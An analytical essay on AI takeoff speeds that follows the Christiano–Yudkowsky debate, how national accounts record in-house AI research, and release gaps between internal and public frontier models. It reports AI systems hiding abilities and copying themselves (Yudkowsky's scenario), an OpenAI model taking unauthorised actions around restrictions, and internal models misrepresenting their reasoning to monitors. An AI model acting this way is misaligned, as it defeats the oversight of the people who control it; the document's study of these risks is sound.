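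In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic argued that Britain was growing at an exceptional rate well before 1700, using population as a rough guide to output. The population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. The rise between 1000 and 1500 was only 0.14% a year, but that rate sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied output 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and conceded that the precedent gave less support than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

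The early acceleration was visible in the leading country but not in the world total. Similarly, detecting the effects of a confined system would require looking inside its developer, which outsiders cannot easily do. The precedent is also no evidence about delays of a few months, because the expansion took about two centuries. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

### Christiano's case that weaker systems come first

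The most disputed premise is that nothing links the two effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that ordinary commercial incentives link them. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles in two.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Output that doubles in eight grows by about 9%, which is Kokotajlo's threshold for a noticeable acceleration. At the present rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so the takeoff Christiano calls slow would be very fast by any historical standard. AI Impacts, a research group, contrasts Christiano's definition with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries.

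Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would affect the economy and military power nearly as much. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, it was almost certainly worth someone's while to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could radically transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime. He reasons similarly that because today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time.

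In terms of the inequality, Christiano expects t_E to come years before t_D and L_E to shrink as AI improves, both of which would lengthen the warning. But he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with him. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about nearly every step by which better AI would enlarge the economy. Yudkowsky mainly expects world output to grow at about its usual rate until the world abruptly ends.

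One of his reasons is regulation. Designing a vaccine already takes as little as a day, he says, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Flawless machine translation would not open borders to foreign workers, because the barriers are mostly legal. A company that was about to end the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators would not approve the car until a few years after the catastrophe. On this view, L_E remains long until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules, and an AI that powerful is already dangerous. Kokotajlo later added the idea to his list of scenarios.

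Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely that every jurisdiction would obstruct all of these. This is a strong reply for the economy as a whole, but regulation delays some uses much more than others. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that the forces that keep AI out of housing are unlikely to keep it out of AI safety work. The same is true of AI research inside a developer, which needs no building permit or clinical trial. The rules that delay economic effects therefore do little to delay the development of a dangerous system.

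Yudkowsky's other main reason is that small improvements in a system can suddenly change its effects. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 others on average behaves very differently from one in which each produces 1.001. He argues that an AI that can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators does nothing suspicious, because it would be caught, while an AI that can hide everything can act without being caught. If he is right, the weaker system exists, as Christiano predicts, but provides no warning.

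Yudkowsky also describes a weaker system that is confined to its developer and has almost no economic effect. In his example, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The next generation works on its own design and produces something much more general. That system realises that it needs to hide its abilities and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky insists that his view does not depend on this story. He uses it to show that a predecessor can contain 95% of the technology without having had 95% of the impact.

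Christiano rejects the idea of what he calls a "weird powerful prototype". Whatever the final system does, he says, earlier systems could do practically the same thing more slowly. If it could improve itself beyond control in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month. He thinks the best projects seldom make giant leaps because they have already made the easy improvements. He also expects that by the time such a system is possible, its developer will be competing with an industry that has invested trillions of dollars. However, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for some time, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day become willing.

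Yudkowsky and Christiano also argue about whether evolution supplies a precedent. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have, but do not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. His reply is a good reason to expect revenue from weaker systems, but a weaker reason to expect a long interval between those systems and a dangerous one, because the usefulness of each system doesn't determine the time between them.

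The evidence since 2021 doesn't settle the dispute. AI companies now earn large sums, which fits Christiano's prediction of rising value in many industries. But Yudkowsky said in the debate that he would be only mildly surprised to see AI become "a pretty big deal" within ten years without general intelligence. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. Christiano predicted that it would do so before a certain kind of explosion, so the lack of a doubling counts against him only if the explosion comes first. He suggested betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but noticed that Yudkowsky could collect only after the world had ended.

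The two views are compatible on one point that matters for confined systems. Christiano's prediction is about the combined effect of all AI systems on the economy. A developer can still keep one system that is well ahead of those on sale, and that system may become dangerous while the economy is growing quickly. Kokotajlo describes such a future, in which weaker AI is incredibly profitable and everyone is alarmed, but people pass the point of no return before world growth accelerates because adoption takes several years.

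### Barnett and Erdil on broad automation

Barnett, whose comment on Kokotajlo's essay supported a long economic delay, later co-wrote one of the main arguments for expecting visible economic effects first. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he and Ege Erdil make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that automating research and development (R&D) is worth less than automating everything else. The second is that AI will do a large share of other people's jobs before it can do all of a researcher's.

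For the first claim they use American productivity figures. Between 1988 and 2022, output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and adding public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. Extra machinery and other capital account for about half, and the remainder comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. They estimate that increasing all labour by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. They conclude that AI companies will earn most of their money from ordinary work rather than R&D.

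For the second claim, Barnett and Erdil examine what researchers do. They took 14 tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others require work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. An AI that could do all of this could probably also do many jobs that are more routine. Barnett and Erdil therefore expect a series of disruptive waves of automation to transform labour markets and public opinion before AI brings explosive economic or technological progress. They also doubt that automated AI research could accelerate for long without more chips for experiments.

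Of Barnett and Erdil's two claims, the first helps explain how a dangerous system confined to its developer could go unnoticed, and only the second gives a reason to expect a warning. In the online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them clarified the first claim, saying that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly outside R&D. If that is right, a confined system that only does research has an especially small effect on output. Barnett and Erdil do accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they mean research in every industry, and AI research is a very small part of that.

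The second claim is less convincing for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. The job still requires long projects, coordination with colleagues and judgement about which experiments to run, so a system that could do all of it could probably do many other office jobs. But that ability changes the economy only when employers use it. Barnett and Erdil's argument holds only if companies are selling such systems widely by the time they use them for their own research.

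*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the article by Epoch's researchers, gives several reasons to think companies will instead concentrate on automating AI research. The first systems that can replace remote workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees. Research also tolerates mistakes, because its value depends mostly on the best ideas, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. AI research is lightly regulated. And AI companies know their own work best and have years of internal records on which to train a model. The reply concedes that Epoch's researchers have thought about the subject for longer, but still argues that, more likely than not, companies will take this route and wider automation will follow from it.

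The reply adds that the most economically valuable use of AI need not be the most strategically important. Automating AI research, chip design, cyberattack and defence, and weapons would do more for a country's power than broad automation, even if it added less to output. This is the more serious problem with using Barnett and Erdil's argument as reassurance, because they measure value by output, and whether an ability is decisive depends on what it lets a system do to the people who might stop it.

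Their expectation of visible waves of automation is still reasonable, because companies need revenue to pay for chips and the obvious way to earn it is to sell systems that do ordinary work. If those waves come years before any developer has a dangerous system, the useful capability has a long head start, as in the second case in the table, and the public gets a warning.

### What a warning from earlier systems tells an observer

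In the second case, the economic figures change 15 months before the point of no return. By then, the models that caused the change are 27 months old. The dangerous system is a different one, which doesn't exist until nine months after the figures appear and has no customers or revenue of its own.

Two countries could report the same rise in productivity in the same month, even if a developer in the first will have a confined system with a decisive ability nine months later, while progress in the second stalls and no such system appears for another decade. The figures would be identical because they record what customers did with the models they could buy. An observer therefore couldn't use them to tell which country was which, when the danger would arrive, or which developer would have the system.

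Such a warning is still useful, because it can persuade a government that AI matters while there is time to act. Legislators could use fifteen months to demand access to AI companies or to pay for safety research. Christiano expected that by the time of very powerful AI "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that governments were alarmed by Covid too, but they let regulators work slowly and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. General alarm may lead to general measures, or to measures that address the wrong problem, such as protecting jobs that AI has begun to replace.

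The valuations of AI companies, which Kokotajlo prefers to world output as a measure, might move earlier than productivity does. They are specific to a company, but a high valuation may reflect the products it sells, the chips it owns or investors' hopes for the whole industry. Investors also cannot price an unreleased model they have never heard of. If productivity and share prices both rise, an observer has good reason to conclude that AI is becoming important and to ask what the developers have not released, but cannot find that out from either figure.

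## What economic statistics record of work done inside a developer

A confined system has no customers, but its developer still pays staff, buys chips and uses electricity. National accounts, the official records used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), include this work and generally value it at what it cost. Spending a given sum on failed experiments therefore adds as much to GDP as spending it on building a decisive ability.

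### Research valued at its cost

Statisticians prefer to value things at the price paid for them. If a company buys an accounting program, statisticians use the purchase price. If the company's own engineers write the program, or its scientists do research that only the company will use, there is no purchase price. National accountants call such in-house work own-account production.

The rules for recording work done inside a developer are in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard that the United Nations publishes with other bodies. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) contains a draft of the 2025 edition. Under the draft, research and development (R&D) is an investment, like a new factory, and its value should ideally reflect the economic benefits its owner can expect from it. If statisticians cannot observe a market value directly, they may use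 the sum of costs, "including the cost of unsuccessful R&D".

According to UNECE (2008), a UN regional commission, the UN Statistical Commission adopted this sum-of-costs convention in 2007 because companies do so much of their research for their own use. The Australian Bureau of Statistics explains that in practice nobody can observe the market value of such research, because its supplier is also its user. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, also uses the sum of costs.

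The draft names AI systems as a kind of software. Under the draft, statisticians should value in-house software at an estimated selling price, and at cost only if they cannot estimate one. For a payroll program, they can probably base the estimate on similar products on the market. A confined model well ahead of anything on sale has no close equivalent, so they would probably have to use its cost. The draft also counts software as an asset only if its owner will use it in production for more than a year. On a strict reading, a model replaced after eight months does not qualify, although the research behind it may.

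The SNA values oil exploration the same way, at what the company spent, regardless of the value of any deposits it found.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, measures own-account software and R&D by their production costs, which include pay, purchased inputs and the use of equipment, according to its handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019). *The evolving treatment of R&D in the US national economic accounts* (2020) reports that until 2013 BEA treated research as a current expense, as company accounts still do, rather than as investment. Own-account work made up $116 billion of the $211 billion that private businesses invested in R&D in 2007, according to figures from Crawford, Lee and colleagues in *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014).

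BEA makes an exception for films, books and music. It values a new film by the income it expects the film to earn, and records that value in the year of release. BEA can do this because studios sell tickets and licences. An AI system confined to its developer has no release year and no sales from which BEA could estimate its value.

### A system that costs $10 billion a year

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running a confined system on its own research, and BEA counts all of it as R&D. Recorded investment is then about $10 billion, whether the research produces nothing or produces results worth a hundred times their cost.

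US output is more than $30 trillion a year, so the programme amounts to about one part in 3,000. If statisticians could observe and record the hundredfold value, they would add $1 trillion, or about 3%, to measured output for the year, and economists would look for the source of the increase.

The effect on growth is smaller still, because growth depends on the change in spending. A developer whose spending rises from nothing to $10 billion in a year adds about 0.03 percentage points to that year's growth. If it spends $10 billion again the next year, it adds nothing to growth, even if its system has improved enormously.

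Statisticians regularly revise their estimates by more than this. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published in October, put annualised output growth between July and September at 3.4%. In November BEA raised the figure to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Over one quarter, 0.9 points at an annual rate is about 0.2% of output, or roughly $65 billion a year. That revision was more than six times as large as the developer's entire programme, even if the programme had started from nothing that quarter. One revision does not establish the usual size, and this one may have been unusually large, but a revision of 0.15 points would have been as large as the programme.

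Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown charts an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, three quarters before the 4.3%. Changes in accounting rules can also affect measured GDP, and the UN Statistics Division expects that applying the sum-of-costs method more consistently under the new SNA may have a significant effect.

BEA adjusts spending on own-account research for inflation by dividing it by a price index built from the costs of wages, materials and other inputs. The resulting quantity does not measure what the research achieved. BEA also adjusts the index for productivity, but only for broad groups of industries, so one developer's exceptional results would hardly change it.

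### How BEA estimates the spending

The example assumes that BEA learns of the $10 billion and classes it as R&D, but neither is certain. BEA counts software as R&D if a company develops it to sell copies, and as own-account software if the company develops it only for itself. A model that its developer never intends to sell might fall into the second category, which BEA estimates quite differently.

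To estimate own-account software, BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wage rate. It halves the result, assuming that these staff spend only about half their time on new or improved software for their employer. It estimates other staff costs and purchased inputs from their usual ratio to pay, and adds an estimate for the use of capital. For the latest quarters, it extrapolates from employment in four computer-related industries.

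This method, which BEA may have changed since 2019, relies on people writing the software. If a confined system lets a developer's programmers write twice as much code while their number and wages stay the same, the estimate does not change. If the developer then dismisses half of them, the estimate of software investment falls, although the company is producing as much software as before or more. The AI Futures Project's automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff, might therefore appear in this part of the accounts as a decline, though at one company it would be too small to notice.

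R&D estimates depend less on headcount. For past years, BEA uses surveys in which companies report their research spending. For the most recent year, it extrapolates from the accounts of publicly traded companies and revenue data for firms that sell research services. A privately held developer doesn't publish such accounts, so its own spending may be missing from the evidence until BEA has the survey results.

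BEA's first estimate for each quarter uses even less information. For business R&D, it relies on what BEA's handbook calls "judgmental trends", the staff's view of how spending is likely to have moved. Because of data limitations, BEA does not publish quarterly figures for individual types of research, so an outsider checking whether AI research had suddenly expanded would find it combined with drug trials and aircraft design.

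### Revenue, productivity and employment

A confined system brings in no revenue. Running it may reduce its developer's revenue if it uses chips that could have served customers. Companies record research as an expense, so spending $10 billion on it lowers the year's reported profit before tax by $10 billion. A developer that put most of its effort into a confined system might look to its investors like a business in trouble.

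Revenue is a better measure of the models on sale. If the growth that the AI Futures Project estimated in late 2025 has continued, frontier AI companies now earn about $80 billion a year, or a quarter of 1% of US output. Nobody outside the companies could tell how much of that revenue came from improvements a confined system had made to the products.

The cost convention also affects productivity statistics, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its productivity estimates partly on GDP, as BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) explains. Suppose 1,000 researchers cost a developer $500 million a year, and a confined system can do all their work for $50 million. If the developer replaces them, the recorded value of its research falls by $450 million, although it gets the same research. If it then spends the savings on running ten times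 as many copies of the system, the recorded value returns to $500 million, even though the developer might now be doing ten times as much research as before.

The benefit of the research reaches productivity figures once it lets the developer sell something better or cheaper. Even then, inflation-adjusted output may understate the change, because people often spend a smaller share of their money on a product that becomes very cheap, and statisticians then give it less weight. If AI made legal advice almost free but left housing as expensive as before, legal advice would count for less in the growth figures and housing for more.

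Employment statistics count people directly, so they don't depend on how anyone values research. But AI developers are small employers. If a developer with 5,000 staff replaced them all with a confined system, US employment of roughly 160 million would fall by about 0.003%. The developer might instead keep its staff and give them more ambitious projects, or hire more people to run its data centres. Changes in employment become informative when thousands of other firms start using AI, which requires someone to sell it to them.

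Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI have a similar limitation. A developer that uses its own commercial model already answers yes, and its answer stays the same after it starts using a much stronger confined one. A more detailed survey might ask how many staff use AI or which tasks it does. That would reveal more about the developer, but its reply would be averaged with those of thousands of other firms. These surveys are designed to track how widely AI has spread, so a system used by only one company barely affects their results.

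### When the figures appear

The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. BEA published its first estimate of total output for the quarter on 29 October and its second on 25 November, with a third to follow. A change in the economy could therefore appear in published figures 29 days later if it happened on the last day of the quarter, or 120 days later if it happened on 1 July. For total output, the measurement lag in the delay inequality is roughly one to four months.

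The lag is longer for research. The October estimate of R&D relied on staff judgement, and the first estimate that could use company reports came eight weeks after the quarter ended. Data on a developer that publishes no accounts would come later still, with the annual survey. Faster publication would help people watching the wider economy but not an observer looking for a confined system, because the figures would still cover only the cost of research, not its results.

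### Chips, buildings and power

Developers can conceal a model far more easily than the machines it runs on. Training and running frontier systems takes very large numbers of chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity. Developers, or the cloud companies that serve them, buy most of this from other firms at prices that statisticians can observe. These purchases are the best evidence that work inside a developer leaves some economic trace.

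The purchases are already easy to see. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The table lists three components of that investment, as reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), alongside what a confined system would add to each. All growth rates are from BEA's first estimate.

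| Type of investment | Growth at an annual rate | What a confined system would add |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 37.4% | The chips and computers bought to run it |
| Software | 9.6% | Little, since estimates for in-house software follow the number of programmers |
| Research and development | 7.5% | The cost of its research, once BEA has the data |

All of these categories include spending unrelated to AI. A hospital's new computers count as information processing equipment, and a car company's engine tests count as R&D. How much 37.4% growth in one category adds to growth in the whole economy also depends on the category's size. If information processing equipment made up 2% of output, it would contribute about 0.75 percentage points to the quarter's growth of 3.4%.

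Imports reduce that contribution. GDP measures production within a country, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a US company spends $10 billion on imported chips, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and GDP does not change. Rainey reports that a surge in imports of AI-related goods such as chips reduced growth in the third quarter. With equipment at 2% of output, the net contribution could therefore range from zero, if every machine came from abroad, to 0.75 percentage points, if American factories made them all.

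Some of AI's effect on growth is indirect. A Japanese news report, Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), says US GDP growth for July–September was revised up to 4.3% mainly because of AI-related consumer spending and business investment. It adds that high-income households led the consumption, and that stock gains had increased their wealth before an AI-led sell-off began. Some of the growth may therefore have come from people spending more because investors' high hopes for AI had made them feel richer.

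The AI build-out may also have negative effects. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, which Rainey thinks happened because data centres displaced home building, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. Estimating AI's total contribution to growth would require settling such questions, most of which concern construction and finance rather than anything an AI system did. Rainey quotes an economist at the bank BNP Paribas who thinks the build-out supports the economy but is not the only thing driving growth.

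AI has affected the US economy, but much of the effect in these figures comes from building data centres and from investors' expectations. That part would look much the same even if the AI systems in those data centres turned out disappointing.

### What inputs can and cannot establish

Data on chips and power are most useful for ruling out developers that could not have a dangerous confined system. A company with a few hundred chips, for example, cannot run thousands of copies of a frontier model. An observer who knows how many chips each company has can therefore make a short list of the developers that could have such a system, and update it as new data centres open. Because data centres take time to build, this information may arrive well before the system does. Figures for GDP, employment and revenue do not provide comparable information.

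However, the ceiling can rise without any new purchases. If a developer finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, it can do with one data centre what previously took ten. A confined system that does AI research might well look for such methods, so the limit that an observer infers from chip purchases would become less reliable when the research was going best.

A developer's purchases are also weak evidence of what its systems can do. Two developers may each train a model on 100,000 chips for three months, but differences in data and method may make one model far better at research, or at deceiving its operators.

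Purchases also don't show how a developer divides its computing between customers and its own research. The same chip can serve customers in the morning and run an experiment at night. If two companies have identical data centres, and one uses 90% of its capacity to serve customers while the other uses 90% for a confined system, their chip purchases are the same and their electricity bills may be close. A developer may also rent its computing, in which case the chips appear as the investment of a cloud company with many other clients.

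An outsider could try to estimate a developer's internal use of computing power by subtracting what its sales seem to require from its total, since the developer presumably uses the rest itself. The method is reasonable but imprecise, because the result depends on how much each unit of computing power earns. Suppose a developer has 100 units and earns $4 billion from customers. If each unit earns $100 million, customers use 40 units and 60 are left for internal work. If competition has pushed earnings down to $50 million a unit, customers use 80 and only 20 are left. Free users make the estimate harder because they use computing power without paying for it, and some new chips may be idle for lack of electricity. The developer knows the true division from its own records, which is why some reporting proposals would have developers disclose it.

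Company valuations may move before official statistics do, but they can fall for reasons unrelated to any system's abilities. Head Topics reports that economists think the rapid growth in business investment may slow as investors examine AI companies' valuations more closely. If that growth slows, chip purchases and share prices could fall together while a system confined to its developer kept improving, using chips the developer already had.

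## How long the strongest model stays inside its developer

Most frontier models eventually go on sale, but each is first confined to its developer for some time. A great deal can happen before release if that period lasts a year, but a week is hardly long enough for a model to get far ahead of what the public knows about AI.

### The release gap and the capability difference

The release gap is the time between a single model's first internal use and its general availability to outsiders. Nobody can calculate it until the model is generally available. The capability difference is how much better a developer's best internal model is than its best public model on a given day.

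If a developer starts using a new model in March and releases it in June, the release gap is three months. The capability difference lasts until June, or longer if the developer has a better model by then. If the next model also takes three months to reach the public but improves on its predecessor by twice as much, the release gap stays the same and the capability difference doubles. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that outsiders would then see AI advance in larger jumps, while people inside the companies would see fairly continuous improvement.

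A developer can also close the capability difference without ever releasing a particular model. If it withholds one model but sells a better one a month later, the public loses little by the decision.

Some models go through a limited release before they are generally available. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview. A model at this stage is no longer a confined system, because it has outside users, but its release gap continues until it is generally available.

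### What lengthens the gap and what shortens it

Safety testing is the most familiar reason for delay. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months while testing and revising them before a possible release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

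Security work can also delay a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities involving GPT-6 Astra, then an upcoming model, until they met stricter security controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the activities were still on hold on 18 August.

A very large model may cost too much to run for millions of customers. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep such models in-house and sell smaller, cheaper models trained to imitate them, a process called distillation. Keeping the large model in-house also stops rivals from distilling it.

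High running costs may not delay a model's release for long. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, in September. Sol cost $1.01 per task, about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24.

Secrecy has also lengthened the gap. OpenAI kept o1, the model that introduced its new approach to reasoning, secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. A company may also gain a research lead by keeping its best model to itself, which gives it more reason to do so as models become more useful to researchers.

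A rule that covers only release gives a company a reason to keep using a model internally and delay selling it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives less of a reason because, as Transformer explains, developers must review their safeguards when they decide either to release a model or to use it extensively in-house. A government can also restrict who may buy a model. In June, Willison (2026) quoted Dean Ball, who was working at OpenAI by July, complaining that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred companies that the US government will allow.

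Ball's main point was revenue, the strongest reason to release a model quickly. Developers recover much of the high cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, and each week of delay shortens that period. A visible lead probably also helps with recruitment, and outside users discover things that staff miss. Redwood Research notes that the public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone.

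AI researchers disagree about which of these pressures will be stronger. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and four expected companies to release them. The other six gave more qualified answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. These are expectations from a small group, but they suggest that past release gaps may be a poor guide to how long companies will keep such models internal.

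### The dated cases

The table collects what is known about several models. "Not established" means that no reliable date is available for the entry.

| Model | Earliest firm date inside the developer | Release | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended about August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not established | Limited access in April 2026 | Not established |
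| OpenAI's mathematics model of May 2026 | Mid-May 2026 at the latest | Still unreleased in July 2026 | More than ten weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | In internal testing by 7 August 2026 | September 2026 | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not established | None; OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 | Still open in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's model behind the mathematics manuscripts | Early October 2026 at the latest | Still unreleased in November 2026 | About seven weeks or more |
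| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not established | 17 November 2026 | Not established |

GPT-4 is the only released model here with even a rough upper limit on how long staff could have used it before release. Redwood Research puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before release. OpenAI reported spending six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. Staff could hardly have used the finished model before pretraining ended, and they may have started real work with it much later.

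OpenAI had more trouble using its mathematics model of May 2026 internally. It had designed the model to work on its own for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that the model often looked for a way around restrictions, where earlier models would stop, and that OpenAI paused its internal use after several unauthorised actions. The company fixed the weaknesses the model had exploited, then resumed limited use. Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks passed between one of these incidents and OpenAI's announcement of it in July, so staff were using the model by mid-May at the latest.

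An unreleased OpenAI model also produced the hundreds of mathematical proofs that the company published in October. Nobody has shown that it was the same model. If it was, OpenAI had kept it in-house for at least six months by late November.

The release gap does not always match the capability difference, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line. The public may never get GPT-6.1 Astra, but it got the successor only about two months after OpenAI decided to hold the earlier model back.

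OpenAI also used that successor internally before releasing it. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report released with the model, has a section on internal deployment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model had already met that threshold.

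Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release, according to a revised version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), but for an unknown length of time. The missing date is usually the first day of internal use, which, unlike a release, is not a public event.

Pauses complicate the count further. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Stopping a model's training delays both its first internal use and its release, so the gap between them need not change. A pause in internal use lengthens the gap, but the model works for less of it. The model gets more working time inside the developer only if the developer delays the release and keeps using it.

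### What employees told Axios

The fullest account of the capability difference is an Axios article from 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that both companies had models "far more powerful" than those they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors.

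The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people, inside and outside the companies, who are familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only and, as Business Today also describes, to give outsiders access through narrower products for business, science and mathematics.

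OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the start of pretraining for a recent model to do more security work. Neither company addressed in its reply how much stronger its unreleased models were.

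Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one disgruntled employee, but they are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The claim "far more powerful" also has no test score or date attached. Mills does limit the claim by saying that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

OpenAI's own figures support part of the account. Two days earlier, the company's chief scientist had published a measure of how well its models predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over text the model has not trained on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction.

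GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared in models scoring below 0.8. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another.

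Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge improvement on OpenAI's perplexity chart from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. GPT-6.2 had been on sale for five days, so by this measure its release did not close the gap between OpenAI's public and internal models.

The chart doesn't show how large the difference is in practice. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The measure covers only pretraining, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The figures confirm that a stronger base model existed inside the company, but the claims about its behaviour still rest on Axios's sources.

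### Whether competition makes the gap too short to matter

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that no company can hold back its best model for long. Redwood Research takes this view, noting that AI companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. It thinks staff therefore learn about new capabilities hardly any sooner than outsiders do, and it attributes the change since GPT-4 and o1 to growing competition.

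In autumn 2026, competition gave GPT-6 Astra's developer a strong commercial reason to release any stronger model it had. Mynavi News reports that by mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Even GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 points on that index, behind Fable 5.2's 65.

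OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were overtaking its best public model. Competition didn't force OpenAI to release it, although it may have hurried the next release. To compete, a company has to sell a model good enough to keep its customers, which need not be its strongest. The best way to stay ahead may be to sell a distilled version and give the full model to its own researchers.

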